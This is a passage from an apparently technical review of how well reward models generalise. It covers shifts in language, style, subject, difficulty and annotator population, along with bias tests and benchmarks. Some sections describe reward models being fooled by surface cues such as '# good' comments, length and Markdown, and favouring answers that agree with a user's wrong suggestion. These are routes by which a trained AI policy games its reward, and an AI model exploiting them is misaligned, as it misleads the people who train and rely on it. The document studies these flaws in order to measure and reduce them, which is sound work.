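The calibration error is the difference between average confidence and accuracy within each of ten confidence bands, averaged across the bands and weighted by the number of predictions in each. On new prompts, accuracy fell by 2 points and calibration improved slightly. Accuracy fell by almost 7 points on new answers, and the model became much too confident.

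LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words in the answers at random. Accuracy fell faster than confidence when the answers were lightly garbled, but when they were heavily garbled, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on clean text. So confidence was least trustworthy for slightly odd answers, which a developer is more likely to meet than very odd ones.

Even replacing the prompts with completely random ones reduced accuracy less than expected. Judging whether a summary is faithful requires comparing it with the original text, so this model was probably relying largely on how the summaries read on their own.

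Translation may have made some of the labels wrong, because a translation system can introduce a mistake into the better summary or smooth over the flaw that made the other one worse. This matters more for answers than for prompts, since translating the prompt leaves both answers intact. LeVine and colleagues raise this problem for heavy word changes but not for translation, and they report no relabelling of the translated pairs. Some of the 7-point drop may therefore come from wrong labels, and having bilingual annotators relabel a sample of the translated pairs would show how much.

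### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

It would help if the reward model's output showed when an input was unfamiliar. LeVine and colleagues tried the energy score, a method borrowed from image and text classifiers:

energy = −log(e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂))

The energy is high when both answers get low scores, and the hope is that this happens on unfamiliar inputs. A randomly picked unfamiliar pair had higher energy than a familiar one 63% of the time for translated prompts, 73% for translated answers and 77% for both, where guessing gives 50%. With only the answers translated, a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly would misclassify 71% of the other, so the energy is too weak a signal to serve as a filter.

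High energy is hard to interpret, partly because the reward offset for each prompt is arbitrary. If two answers score 3 and 2, subtracting 5 from both raises the energy from −3.3 to 1.7 without changing the predicted preference, so high energy might only reflect a low offset. It might also mean that both answers are bad but similar to answers in the training data.

The energy score may still be useful despite this objection, since it tends to beat plain confidence on ordinary classifiers, whose outputs can shift in the same way. But a new topic can bring a new offset that raises or lowers the energy, so anyone who wants to use the score has to check it on their own reward model and on realistic new inputs.

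### Changing the wording and the style

Translation changes every word, so smaller edits make it easier to see what a reward model is responding to. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 changes to pairs of answers from the first version of RewardBench. None of the changes should affect which answer is better. Some are harmless, such as paraphrasing or adding spaces around punctuation. Others are meant to mislead the model, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one.

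Their maths test shows how an ordinary benchmark can hide a shortcut. In RewardBench's maths problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats without changing the mathematics cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the format must have caused the drop.

Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, and all of them lost accuracy. Among the seven explicit ones, the model that ranked first on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. They also trained a reward model in the standard way and measured its drop on each part of the benchmark:

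| Part of RewardBench | Original accuracy | Drop from paraphrasing | Drop from the other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 5.0 points | 15.9 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 6.6 points | 17.1 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 11.8 points | 9.1 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 4.9 points | 21.9 points |

The paraphrasing column is more relevant to ordinary use, since few users write misleading comments after each line of code. Another language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers only spot-checked that they kept the original meaning, so here too a little of the drop may come from changes that made the original labels wrong.

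In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) varied both style and substance. For each prompt, they collected a correct and an incorrect answer, or a safe and an unsafe one, and prepared each in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine results per prompt, which they average into three accuracies. "Normal" accuracy covers pairs in the same style, "easy" accuracy covers pairs in which the correct answer is more elaborate, and "hard" accuracy covers pairs in which the incorrect answer is more elaborate.

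The drop from normal to hard shows how much style interferes with judgment. The first two rows of the table are from Liu and colleagues, and the rest are newer results from *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
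| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The first model had the best average in 2024, but it did worse than chance when the incorrect answer looked more elaborate, scoring 28% on the hard maths pairs. SOLAR, an implicit reward model, leaned slightly the other way. The best of the newer models scores only 3 points lower on hard pairs than on normal ones, but Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which the Rufus-Air team used in training, still scores 16 points lower.

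These gains are real, but RM-Bench has been public since October 2024 and developers know what it tests. A good score shows that a model resists being misled by length and Markdown in pairs built this way, but other surface features could still mislead it.

### Looking inside the reward model

Researchers can look for a feature in the reward model's internal representation instead of editing answers. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does this for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its benchmark, MRMBench, freezes the reward model and trains a small classifier, or probe, to predict each quality from the representation. The easy version has two labels per quality ("correct" and "incorrect"), and the hard version adds a third ("partially correct").

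One of the strongest models, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard version, where its probe scored 87.3% for harmlessness but only 51.5% for correctness. No model scored near the top on all six qualities.

Some of the high scores are weaker evidence than they seem. On the easy version, several models of quite different sizes scored exactly 90.9% for complexity, and several scored exactly 82.2% for verbosity, as would happen if the probes always gave the most common label.

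Probing is also limited because a representation can contain information that doesn't affect the score. Suppose the representation has just two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, and the last layer gives correctness a weight of 0 and length a weight of 1. A probe would read correctness perfectly, but the reward model would rank answers by length alone. MRMBench measures which information a reward model could use. Finding out which information affects its scores requires changing the representation and measuring how the scores change.

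Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found the direction in the representation that separates long correct answers from concise ones, removed it and scored the answers again. For the same DeBERTa model that LeVine and colleagues tested, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy over five reward models fell by less than a point, so the models' accuracy depended little on that direction. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, suppressed less than 2% of the neurons in two smaller reward models, which made the models less sensitive to several surface features. Most of those neurons were in early layers.

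With all these methods, someone has to suspect a feature before testing it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead starts from the reward model's rankings, generates possible reasons for them and filters those reasons with counterfactual checks. From 50 pairs scored by one open model, RM-Mistral-7B, it produced six candidate features. They included redundant elaboration and two features that a test for length alone would have missed: prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers.

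Representations may also help flag doubtful scores. Wang and colleagues grouped the representations of labelled answers into clusters, then trained a policy while discarding any answer that lay far from every cluster. The policy beat its starting model in 62.5% of comparisons, against about 57% with no filter and 54% when they discarded the same number of answers at random. These win rates are encouraging but tentative, because they come from a single training run with GPT-4 as the judge.

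### Whether newer models repeat the 2023 failures

Fein and colleagues tested four recent reward models and the older DeBERTa model, and found that length biased all five. DeBERTa favoured long answers, while several of the newer models penalised them, to the point of preferring a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

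Reward models also still tend to favour answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The reward model then preferred the answer that agreed with the user in 24% of cases for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, 31% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 58% for a model from the Allen Institute for AI and 63% for the DeBERTa model. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time and scores 86.5% on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, so a model that resists elaborate style can still be swayed by a user's wrong suggestion.

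All five models also gave lower scores to hedged answers. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, and when both answers were wrong, they gave a higher score to the one stated without hedging.

More recent tests also found a link with predictable text, but it was weak. Fein and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to one language model compared with others, and found correlations with the reward of about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. These correlations can't be compared directly with the 0.7 in GENIES, which relates accuracies across datasets. The tests also didn't include offers of money for disobeying, so they don't show whether current models would still fail in that way.

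Removing one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to a recent reward model's scores and trained a policy on the adjusted scores. The policy's answers became shorter, as intended, but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. A reward model that passes a length test may therefore still need tests for hedging and agreement.

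### A worked test for length bias

A cheap first look needs only existing preference pairs. Take the pairs, record whether the reward model ranked the preferred answer higher, and fit:

log-odds of a correct ranking = β₀ + β₁ × (length of preferred answer − length of rejected answer)

Here β₁ measures how strongly length affects the reward model's choice, and β₀ gives the expected accuracy when both answers are equally long. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) used this method on pairs about utilitarian judgments and found β₁ between 0.07 and 0.14 per token. At 0.1, ten extra tokens raise an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 73%. Yet accuracy at equal length was within 3 percentage points of the raw accuracy, so raw accuracy alone would not have revealed the bias.

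This method has a weakness, because longer answers usually differ in other ways too. A controlled test avoids this problem. Fein and colleagues ran a maths experiment with a concise correct answer, a long correct one and a wrong one of ordinary length. The version below adds a long wrong answer, so that both the correct and the wrong answers have a long version.

1. Choose 1,000 questions with checkable answers.
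2. For each, collect a short correct answer and a short wrong one of similar length.
3. Expand both to about three times the length without adding or correcting any claim. Check a sample by hand.
4. Score all four answers.
5. Compute the accuracy for each of the four ways of pairing a correct answer with a wrong one.

Here are four hypothetical outcomes, in percent:

| Reward model | Both short | Both long | Only the correct answer long | Only the wrong answer long |
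|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length bias | 81 | 80 | 81 | 80 |
| Favours long answers | 82 | 80 | 93 | 61 |
| Favours short answers | 82 | 80 | 64 | 92 |
| Weak at maths, no length bias | 56 | 55 | 56 | 55 |

The main result is the third column minus the fourth, which is 32 points for the model that favours long answers. If that model got 350 of the 1,000 questions right only when the correct answer was long, and 30 right only when the wrong answer was long, the standard error is √((0.35 + 0.03 − 0.32²) / 1,000), or 1.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 29 to 35 points.

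The tester should fix a tolerance before scoring anything, say 5 points. If the whole interval lies above +5 or below −5, the model fails, because its ranking of right and wrong answers depends on their length. If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5, the model passes. Otherwise, the tester should add more questions. Scoring a long correct answer above a short correct one doesn't count as a failure, since some readers want to see the working.

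Another useful control is to have the same writer or language model reword the short answers without lengthening them, then repeat the comparisons. If accuracy shifts as much as it did in the length test, the reward model may be reacting to the rewriter's style, and the result can't be attributed to length.

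## Transfer to harder tasks, other subjects and other languages

Developers rarely have preference data for every subject and language in their users' requests, or for problems so hard that people can barely judge the answers. They train the reward model on the examples annotators have labelled and rely on it to generalise to the rest.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

In an early test, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained reward models on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They then tested the models on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with no further training. The table shows how often the larger reward model and two simpler judges agreed with a single annotator.

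| Judge | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Reward model (6.7 billion parameters) | 69.7% | 66.5% |
| Always picking the longer summary | 56.9% | 62.4% |

On news summaries, the reward model agreed with an annotator almost as often as a second annotator did. It could still be below the best possible accuracy, since an agreement rate of 66.9% is consistent with a best possible accuracy of anywhere from 67% to 79%. The third row is more worrying because the reward model beat the length rule by 12.8 points on Reddit summaries but by only 4.1 points on news summaries. A preference for longer summaries could therefore explain much of its apparent success on news.

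Length probably doesn't explain all of the reward model's agreement with annotators. On a small set of news pairs where the researchers combined the votes of at least three annotators, the reward model agreed with the group 80% of the time and the length rule 57.5%. The standard errors of 6 and 8 points imply only about 40 pairs, but the difference is large.

The same team's annotators judged both the Reddit and the news summaries, so the standard probably changed little. But the researchers trained no comparison reward model on news preferences, so the transfer gap is unknown. A policy trained with the Reddit reward model averaged 5.25 out of 7 on news, close to the 5.40 of a model of the same size trained on the articles' published summaries. However, those published summaries were a weak target, scoring 5.54 compared with 6.23 for the first three sentences of each article.

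### From maths to law and philosophy

Going from maths to law is a much larger shift than going from Reddit to news. Most of the evidence on shifts this large comes from step-level reward models (also called process reward models), which score each step of a solution from 0 to 1 for correctness. They learn from labels on individual steps rather than from preference pairs, and most of those labels come from maths.

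*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested maths-trained reward models on college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. A policy generated 16 solutions per question, and each solution received the score of its lowest-scoring step. A weighted vote then added up the scores of the solutions that reached each answer and picked the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions reach answer B with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two reach answer C with 0.9 and 0.8. A plain majority vote picks B, but the weighted vote picks C by 1.7 to 0.7. If the reward model gave every solution the same score, the two votes would always agree, so the gain over the plain vote measures how much the scores help.

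| Subject | Plain vote | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| All except maths | 56.6% | +0.4 | +0.7 |

Each subject has about 150 questions at most, so the 4.8-point gain in maths is about seven questions and the 0.3-point gain in philosophy is half a question. That is too few questions to rank law against history. It is clearer that the gains are mostly in maths and the subjects that use it.

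Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a maths-trained model on solutions from all 14 subjects and reported a gain of 7.9 points in law, against 1.3 for Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM. The larger gain shows that Qwen's result in law was not small merely because the policy never found the right answer or the plain vote had already picked it. The 6.6-point difference between the models reflects background knowledge as well as transfer. Qwen's model was built from a language model specialised in maths, and a similar Qwen-based model stayed behind the Llama-based one even after training on the same mixed data.

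In a better-controlled comparison, two copies of one Llama-based reward model received the same amount of new training data in the same format, but one got only maths questions and the other got a random mixture of subjects. The copy trained on the mixture did better outside maths and slightly better in maths too, so the lack of other subjects in the training data was part of the problem.

This supports training on many subjects, but it doesn't show that such training carries over to a new one, because the training questions covered every subject in the test. Testing that would require training on 13 subjects and evaluating on the fourteenth. The method also depends on an answer key, which a larger language model was given when it labelled the steps. The researchers agreed with 83% of the solutions it marked as fully correct. Without the answer and the definitions of good and bad steps, that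 figure fell to 7%.

### Code and science

Transfer from maths to code seems easier than transfer to philosophy. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) found that step-level reward models improved code generation on most of the tasks it tested, including when the models were trained on maths data. Code, like maths, consists of long chains of exact steps, so this finding is compatible with the poor results in philosophy.

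*GPRM* (2026) describes a small step-level model built for maths and compares it with ordinary reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The table shows some of the results in percent. Guessing would score about 50.

| Reward model | Maths (MATH) | Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | Graduate science (GPQA) | Python (MBPP-Plus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPRM-4B | 71 | 67 | 58 | 65 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 79 | 77 | 59 | 68 |
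| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 73 | 67 | 55 | 44 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 65 | 70 | 57 | 49 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70 | 64 | 57 | 52 |

GPRM scores 13 points lower on graduate science than on maths, but the best general-purpose model in the table scores only one point higher than GPRM on the same science questions. All five models are close to guessing there, so their scores reflect the questions more than the effect of training on maths. The models differ much more on Python. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters and does well on mixed subjects, yet it is at chance on code. These general-purpose models are about two years old, and newer ones may do better.

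Even a reward model that scores well on Python pairs has been tested on only a narrow part of programming. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) point out in *Themis* that earlier benchmarks mostly paired working and buggy Python solutions to old competition problems. Their benchmark has about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages and covers speed, memory use, readability and security as well as correctness. They tested more than 50 reward models and found that existing ones had limited ability to judge anything but correctness. A developer who wants readable code therefore can't rely on a reward model just because it is good at detecting bugs.

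Many of the Themis pairs come from changes programmers made to their own code on GitHub. That makes them realistic, but a commit that improves readability may also slow the program down. A tester using such pairs should check that the newer version is better on the quality being tested.

### From easy problems to hard ones

People can label answers to problems they understand, but developers also want to train policies on problems that are too hard for their annotators. Researchers imitate this situation with hard problems whose answers they already know:

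1. Sort problems by a measure of difficulty fixed in advance, such as the level of the competition they come from.
2. Train the reward model on the easy problems only.
3. Have a policy write many solutions to each hard problem, and check the final answers against the key.
4. Measure how often the reward model scores a correct solution above an incorrect one for the same problem.
5. Train a comparison model on hard problems and compute the transfer gap.

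In the influential 2024 paper *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues trained step-level reward models on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, and used them to score solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5. A 34-billion-parameter policy reached 52.5% on a 500-problem test when the scores were used to choose among 1,024 solutions per problem, although people had supervised only the easy levels. The test also includes easy problems, so this figure is not the policy's accuracy on hard ones.

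This is more encouraging than the result of Burns and colleagues, whose student models recovered only about 10% of the gap on ChatGPT's preference data. The experiments differ in two important ways. Sun and colleagues had reliable labels on easy problems, while Burns and colleagues had a weak model's labels on problems of ordinary difficulty. Maths problems also have right answers, unlike many chat preferences.

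Later results show that doing well on easy problems is a poor guide to which reward model will do best on hard ones. ProcessBench, a benchmark for step-level models, asks for the first wrong step in a solution, or a verdict that every step is right. Its score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and sound solutions, so a model that never finds an error scores 0. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports these scores, with the easiest problems on the left:

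| Reward model | GSM8K (school) | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 59.0 | 48.0 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |

The larger Skywork model beat Math-Shepherd by 23 points on school problems but lost to it by 2 to 3 points on the two olympiad sets. The researchers also trained their own small model on MATH problems alone. It beat the smaller Skywork model on both olympiad sets, although its average over all four sets was slightly lower.

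The steep fall from left to right is harder to interpret. Olympiad solutions tend to have more steps, so finding the first wrong one is harder even for a judge who understands the mathematics equally well. Without a comparison model trained on olympiad problems, we can't tell how much of the fall comes from poor transfer.

Solution length can also distort the combined step score. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) multiplies the step scores. If every step scores 0.95, a 5-step solution gets 0.77 and a 20-step solution gets 0.36. A careful long solution can then score lower than a short one with a mistake. Taking the lowest step score, as Zeng and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem, and in their tests it worked better than taking the average or the last score.

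### Problems with no answer key

Easy-to-hard tests matter mainly because they might show how well reward models judge problems that nobody can check. The argument is that if a reward model trained on easy problems still judges hard ones correctly wherever there is an answer key, it will probably judge correctly where there isn't one.

Transfer from one kind of hard problem to another requires the two to be hard for similar reasons. An olympiad problem is hard because the solution is long and takes ingenuity, but each step is right or wrong. A research plan can be hard to judge because the evidence will arrive years later and experts disagree about what matters. Skill at following long derivations may not help much in judging a research plan.

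The argument also holds only if no answers to the hard problems leaked into the reward model's development. Pretraining text contains many worked olympiad problems, which may make the transfer look better than it would be on new ones. Tuning on the hard set also leaks answers, and it is impossible for problems without an answer key.

Two recent benchmarks of AI research skill suggest that the step from checkable to uncheckable tasks is large. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs a series of experiments on a fixed problem, and a coding agent runs them and reports the results. The final result has a measurable score. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experimental computing power of the best human expert to reach the same score.

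The other benchmark, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), has no such score. It tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher rated at least 2 points apart on a 5-point scale with strong confidence. Other researchers' ratings matched that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time.

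Even that 60% may be luck. A model guessing at random would score at least that high on 92 pairs about 4% of the time, so if all 19 models tested were guessing independently, at least one would reach 60% about half the time. There is some evidence of real skill, since longer reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, and raised it by the same amount when the model rated one proposal at a time. No other model improved with longer reasoning in both formats.

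These models are prompted judges, general language models given instructions and two proposals, rather than reward models trained on researchers' preferences. A trained reward model might do better or worse. Some of the judges' mistakes look fixable. Swapping the order of the proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs that shared one, though there were only 18 such pairs.

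The human labels are also open to doubt. One reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, a discussion site, estimated that the researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, and argued that neither they nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The published schedule supports the estimate, with 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore measured agreement with considered first impressions, on the minority of pairs where those impressions are fairly stable. This agreement does not show whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research.

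The contrast with TasteVal is confounded too, because the August test included Opus 5 but not Opus 5.5, and because a model that runs experiments can learn from its failures, while a judge of proposals gets no feedback. Still, anyone who wants to use a reward model on work that can't be checked should collect expert judgments of that work and test the model on them, rather than rely on its results in maths.

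### From one language to another

Most preference data is in English. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a reward model trained on preferences in one language could improve a policy in another, for summaries and open-ended conversation. People preferred the improved policy to the original, in some settings more than 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of transfer, because a reward model that rewarded only fluency or detail might also have improved the policy. The stronger evidence is that a reward model trained on another language sometimes produced a better policy than one trained on the policy's own language.

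Gureja and colleagues reported less favourable results the same year, when they introduced M-RewardBench, a version of RewardBench in 23 languages. Reward models were noticeably less accurate outside English, especially in languages with little training text, and which response they preferred in the same pair could change with the language. Yet in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues found that English-trained reward models beat those trained in the target language by 3 to 4% on a multilingual version of RewardBench.

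These results are compatible, because a transfer gap is the shortfall against a reward model trained in the target language, and a drop in accuracy between languages doesn't measure that. An English-trained model could fall from 85% in English to 78% in Korean and still beat a model trained on Korean pairs, which might score only 75% because the Korean data is smaller or poorly translated.

Translation is the main threat to the validity of all such tests. M-RewardBench consists largely of translated English pairs, and reward models scored higher on it when the translations were better. Some apparent failures may be due to wrong labels, as with the translated summaries that LeVine and colleagues used. One control is to translate the pairs into Korean and back into English. If accuracy falls as much on the back-translated pairs as it did on the Korean ones, the cause is probably translation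 rather than the reward model's ability in Korean.

A reward model can also be equally accurate in two languages but choose differently between the same responses. If it scores 80% in both and its mistakes fall on entirely different pairs, it will reverse its choice on 40% of all pairs. Testers should count these reversals as well as compare average accuracy.

Some aspects of transfer are easier to check between programming languages, because running two programs can show which one works. Paul and colleagues report strong transfer between programming languages when the training preferences are diverse. No such test exists for tone or politeness in human languages, and preference pairs translated from English still contain the questions that English speakers asked. A developer launching in Korea therefore needs questions from Korean users, with answers that Korean speakers have judged.

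## Transfer to other people and other stated wishes

Judgments from Korean speakers would still come from particular people, and other Korean speakers might choose differently. When developers claim that a reward model generalises to new people, they may mean that it predicts the judgments of new annotators who follow the same instructions, that it predicts the judgments of people from other populations, or that it scores responses according to a wish stated in the prompt. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

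### New annotators with the same instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports the best-known test of whether reward models transfer to new annotators. The researchers divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group once. The reward models matched 72.4% of choices by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those left out. Every group took both roles, so differences in how predictable the groups are should largely cancel out. Two annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so 69.6% is a good result.

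However, the annotators had a lot in common. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and chose them with a screening test. They all followed the same detailed instructions, and the researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room. A reward model could therefore predict the left-out group's preferences by learning OpenAI's rules. For example, the researchers told annotators to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect that this made InstructGPT hedge too much. A reward model that favoured hedging would have predicted the left-out annotators' preferences well, because they had the same instruction, even if the hedging annoyed users.

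PRISM, the dataset of preferences from people in many countries, allows a test with more varied annotators, because participants rated answers in their own conversations. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 1,113 participants and tested it on 278 others. The model ranked 64.0% of their pairs correctly. Size seems to help little, since *P-GenRM* (2026) reports about 63% on a personalised version of PRISM for ordinary reward models with both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Neither figure shows how much less accurate the models are on new people. Some of the errors must come from participants who rated inconsistently.

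A test on new people can still be too easy if they resemble the people in the training data. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a small reward model on 25 different subsets of users and compared its predictions for each pair of answers with and without that pair's user in the training data. On PRISM, the reward model relied heavily on which of 21 language models had written an answer. This shortcut still works for new participants because they compare answers from the same 21 models.

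On another dataset, Community Alignment, predictions were much worse for unseen users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users came from a second recruitment wave that aimed to include more people with less education, so the cause could be their education or how the researchers found them. A random split puts some of these users in both training and test data. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users, or all answers from particular language models.

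### How an average can fail a minority

Suppose 80% of users want only the result of a calculation, and the other 20% also want to see the working. In half of the test pairs, only one answer is correct, and 90% of each group prefer it. In the other half, both answers are correct but only one shows the working, and 90% of each group choose the version their group wants. The prompts don't indicate which group a user belongs to.

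On the pairs that differ in working, the share of all users who prefer the short answer is:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A reward model trained on everyone's choices will score the short answer about 1.05 points higher, which corresponds to 74%. Its expected accuracy is:

| Pairs | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer is wrong | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Only one answer shows the working | 90% | 10% | 74% |
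| All pairs | 90% | 50% | 82% |

No reward model could exceed 82% here without information about who is asking, and this one is also perfectly calibrated over all users. Yet for the minority it is no better than chance. More data of the same kind would not help, because the model gives each answer to a prompt the same score for every user.

Testers can find this problem only if they record who gave each label. A test set of 1,000 pairs would contain about 200 from the minority. The 95% interval around their 50% would then be plus or minus 7 points, which is wide but enough to tell 50% from 90%.

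### Differences between countries and groups

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested two general-purpose reward models on PRISM participants from seven countries. It left out the United States and the United Kingdom, which it treated as the majority. It also trained each model further on each country's own preferences. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

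| Country | Tülu 3, general | Tülu 3, country-trained | OpenAssistant, general | OpenAssistant, country-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 68.8 | 69.6 | 60.4 | 63.6 |
| Australia | 66.2 | 65.0 | 59.6 | 59.9 |
| Chile | 63.6 | 63.6 | 54.5 | 60.0 |
| South Africa | 63.4 | 61.5 | 64.1 | 61.8 |
| Israel | 62.7 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| New Zealand | 61.6 | 65.7 | 56.6 | 62.6 |
| Mexico | 51.6 | 52.2 | 51.6 | 60.9 |
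| Average | 62.6 | 62.9 | 58.6 | 62.1 |

The 17-point difference between Canada and Mexico for Tülu 3 is between accuracies on different test sets, so it does not by itself show poor transfer. The transfer gap averages only 0.3 points for Tülu 3 and 3.6 for OpenAssistant, an older and smaller model. The Mexican pairs may be harder to predict, or there may have been too few of them to train on.

The samples are also small. The Mexican percentages imply a test set of only 122 pairs, so the interval around 51.6% is about plus or minus 9 points, even if the pairs are independent. They probably aren't, because the test pairs came from 15% of each country's participants, and a country needed only slightly more than 20 participants to qualify. Some of these results may describe only a handful of people. All the conversations were in English, which excludes most people in Mexico and Chile.

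PRISM may also understate how much people differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, a person's choice between them doesn't show which kind they prefer.

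To see how common the problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using answers written to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when language models generated four answers to the same prompts in the usual way, at least one of the four reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Policies trained on PRISM's answers also learned such values poorly. A small gap between countries on PRISM is therefore compatible with large differences on questions its answers did not cover.

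In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score the options in American opinion survey questions, converted the scores into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The closest matches included people from the American South and people with less formal education.

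This is evidence of a shared tilt, but the size of the match is hard to interpret. A reward model that gives every option nearly the same score will produce nearly equal percentages, so it will resemble any group whose answers are evenly split. The reward models also date from 2024 or earlier. In addition, choosing a survey option is different from choosing between two chatbot replies.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), tests reward models on ten languages and cultures. The reward model has to pick the culturally appropriate answer out of four, so chance is 25%. The best model averaged 76.5%, and questions about values were the hardest. Language models wrote the answers, using correct cultural references for the right answer and mismatched ones for the others, so the benchmark tests knowledge of a culture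 more than the choices its members would make.

A reward model can give different groups different scores and still be equally accurate for each. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test in which only a demographic detail in the prompt changed and the answer stayed identical. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gave systematically higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person. This could be a constant added to the score of every answer to a given prompt, which would not change how the model ranks those answers. In the same experiment, the model also gave higher scores to content tailored to the prompt, which does affect rankings. Training a policy on these scores would make it more likely to answer differently depending on the demographic detail.

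### RMGAP: does the score follow the prompt?

If the prompt contains the user's wish, a single reward model can in principle serve both groups in the calculation example. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, test whether reward models respond to such information. They built each of the 1,097 items in their benchmark as follows:

1. Take a prompt from an existing dataset, such as a request to define armed robbery.
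2. Have language models write four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure.
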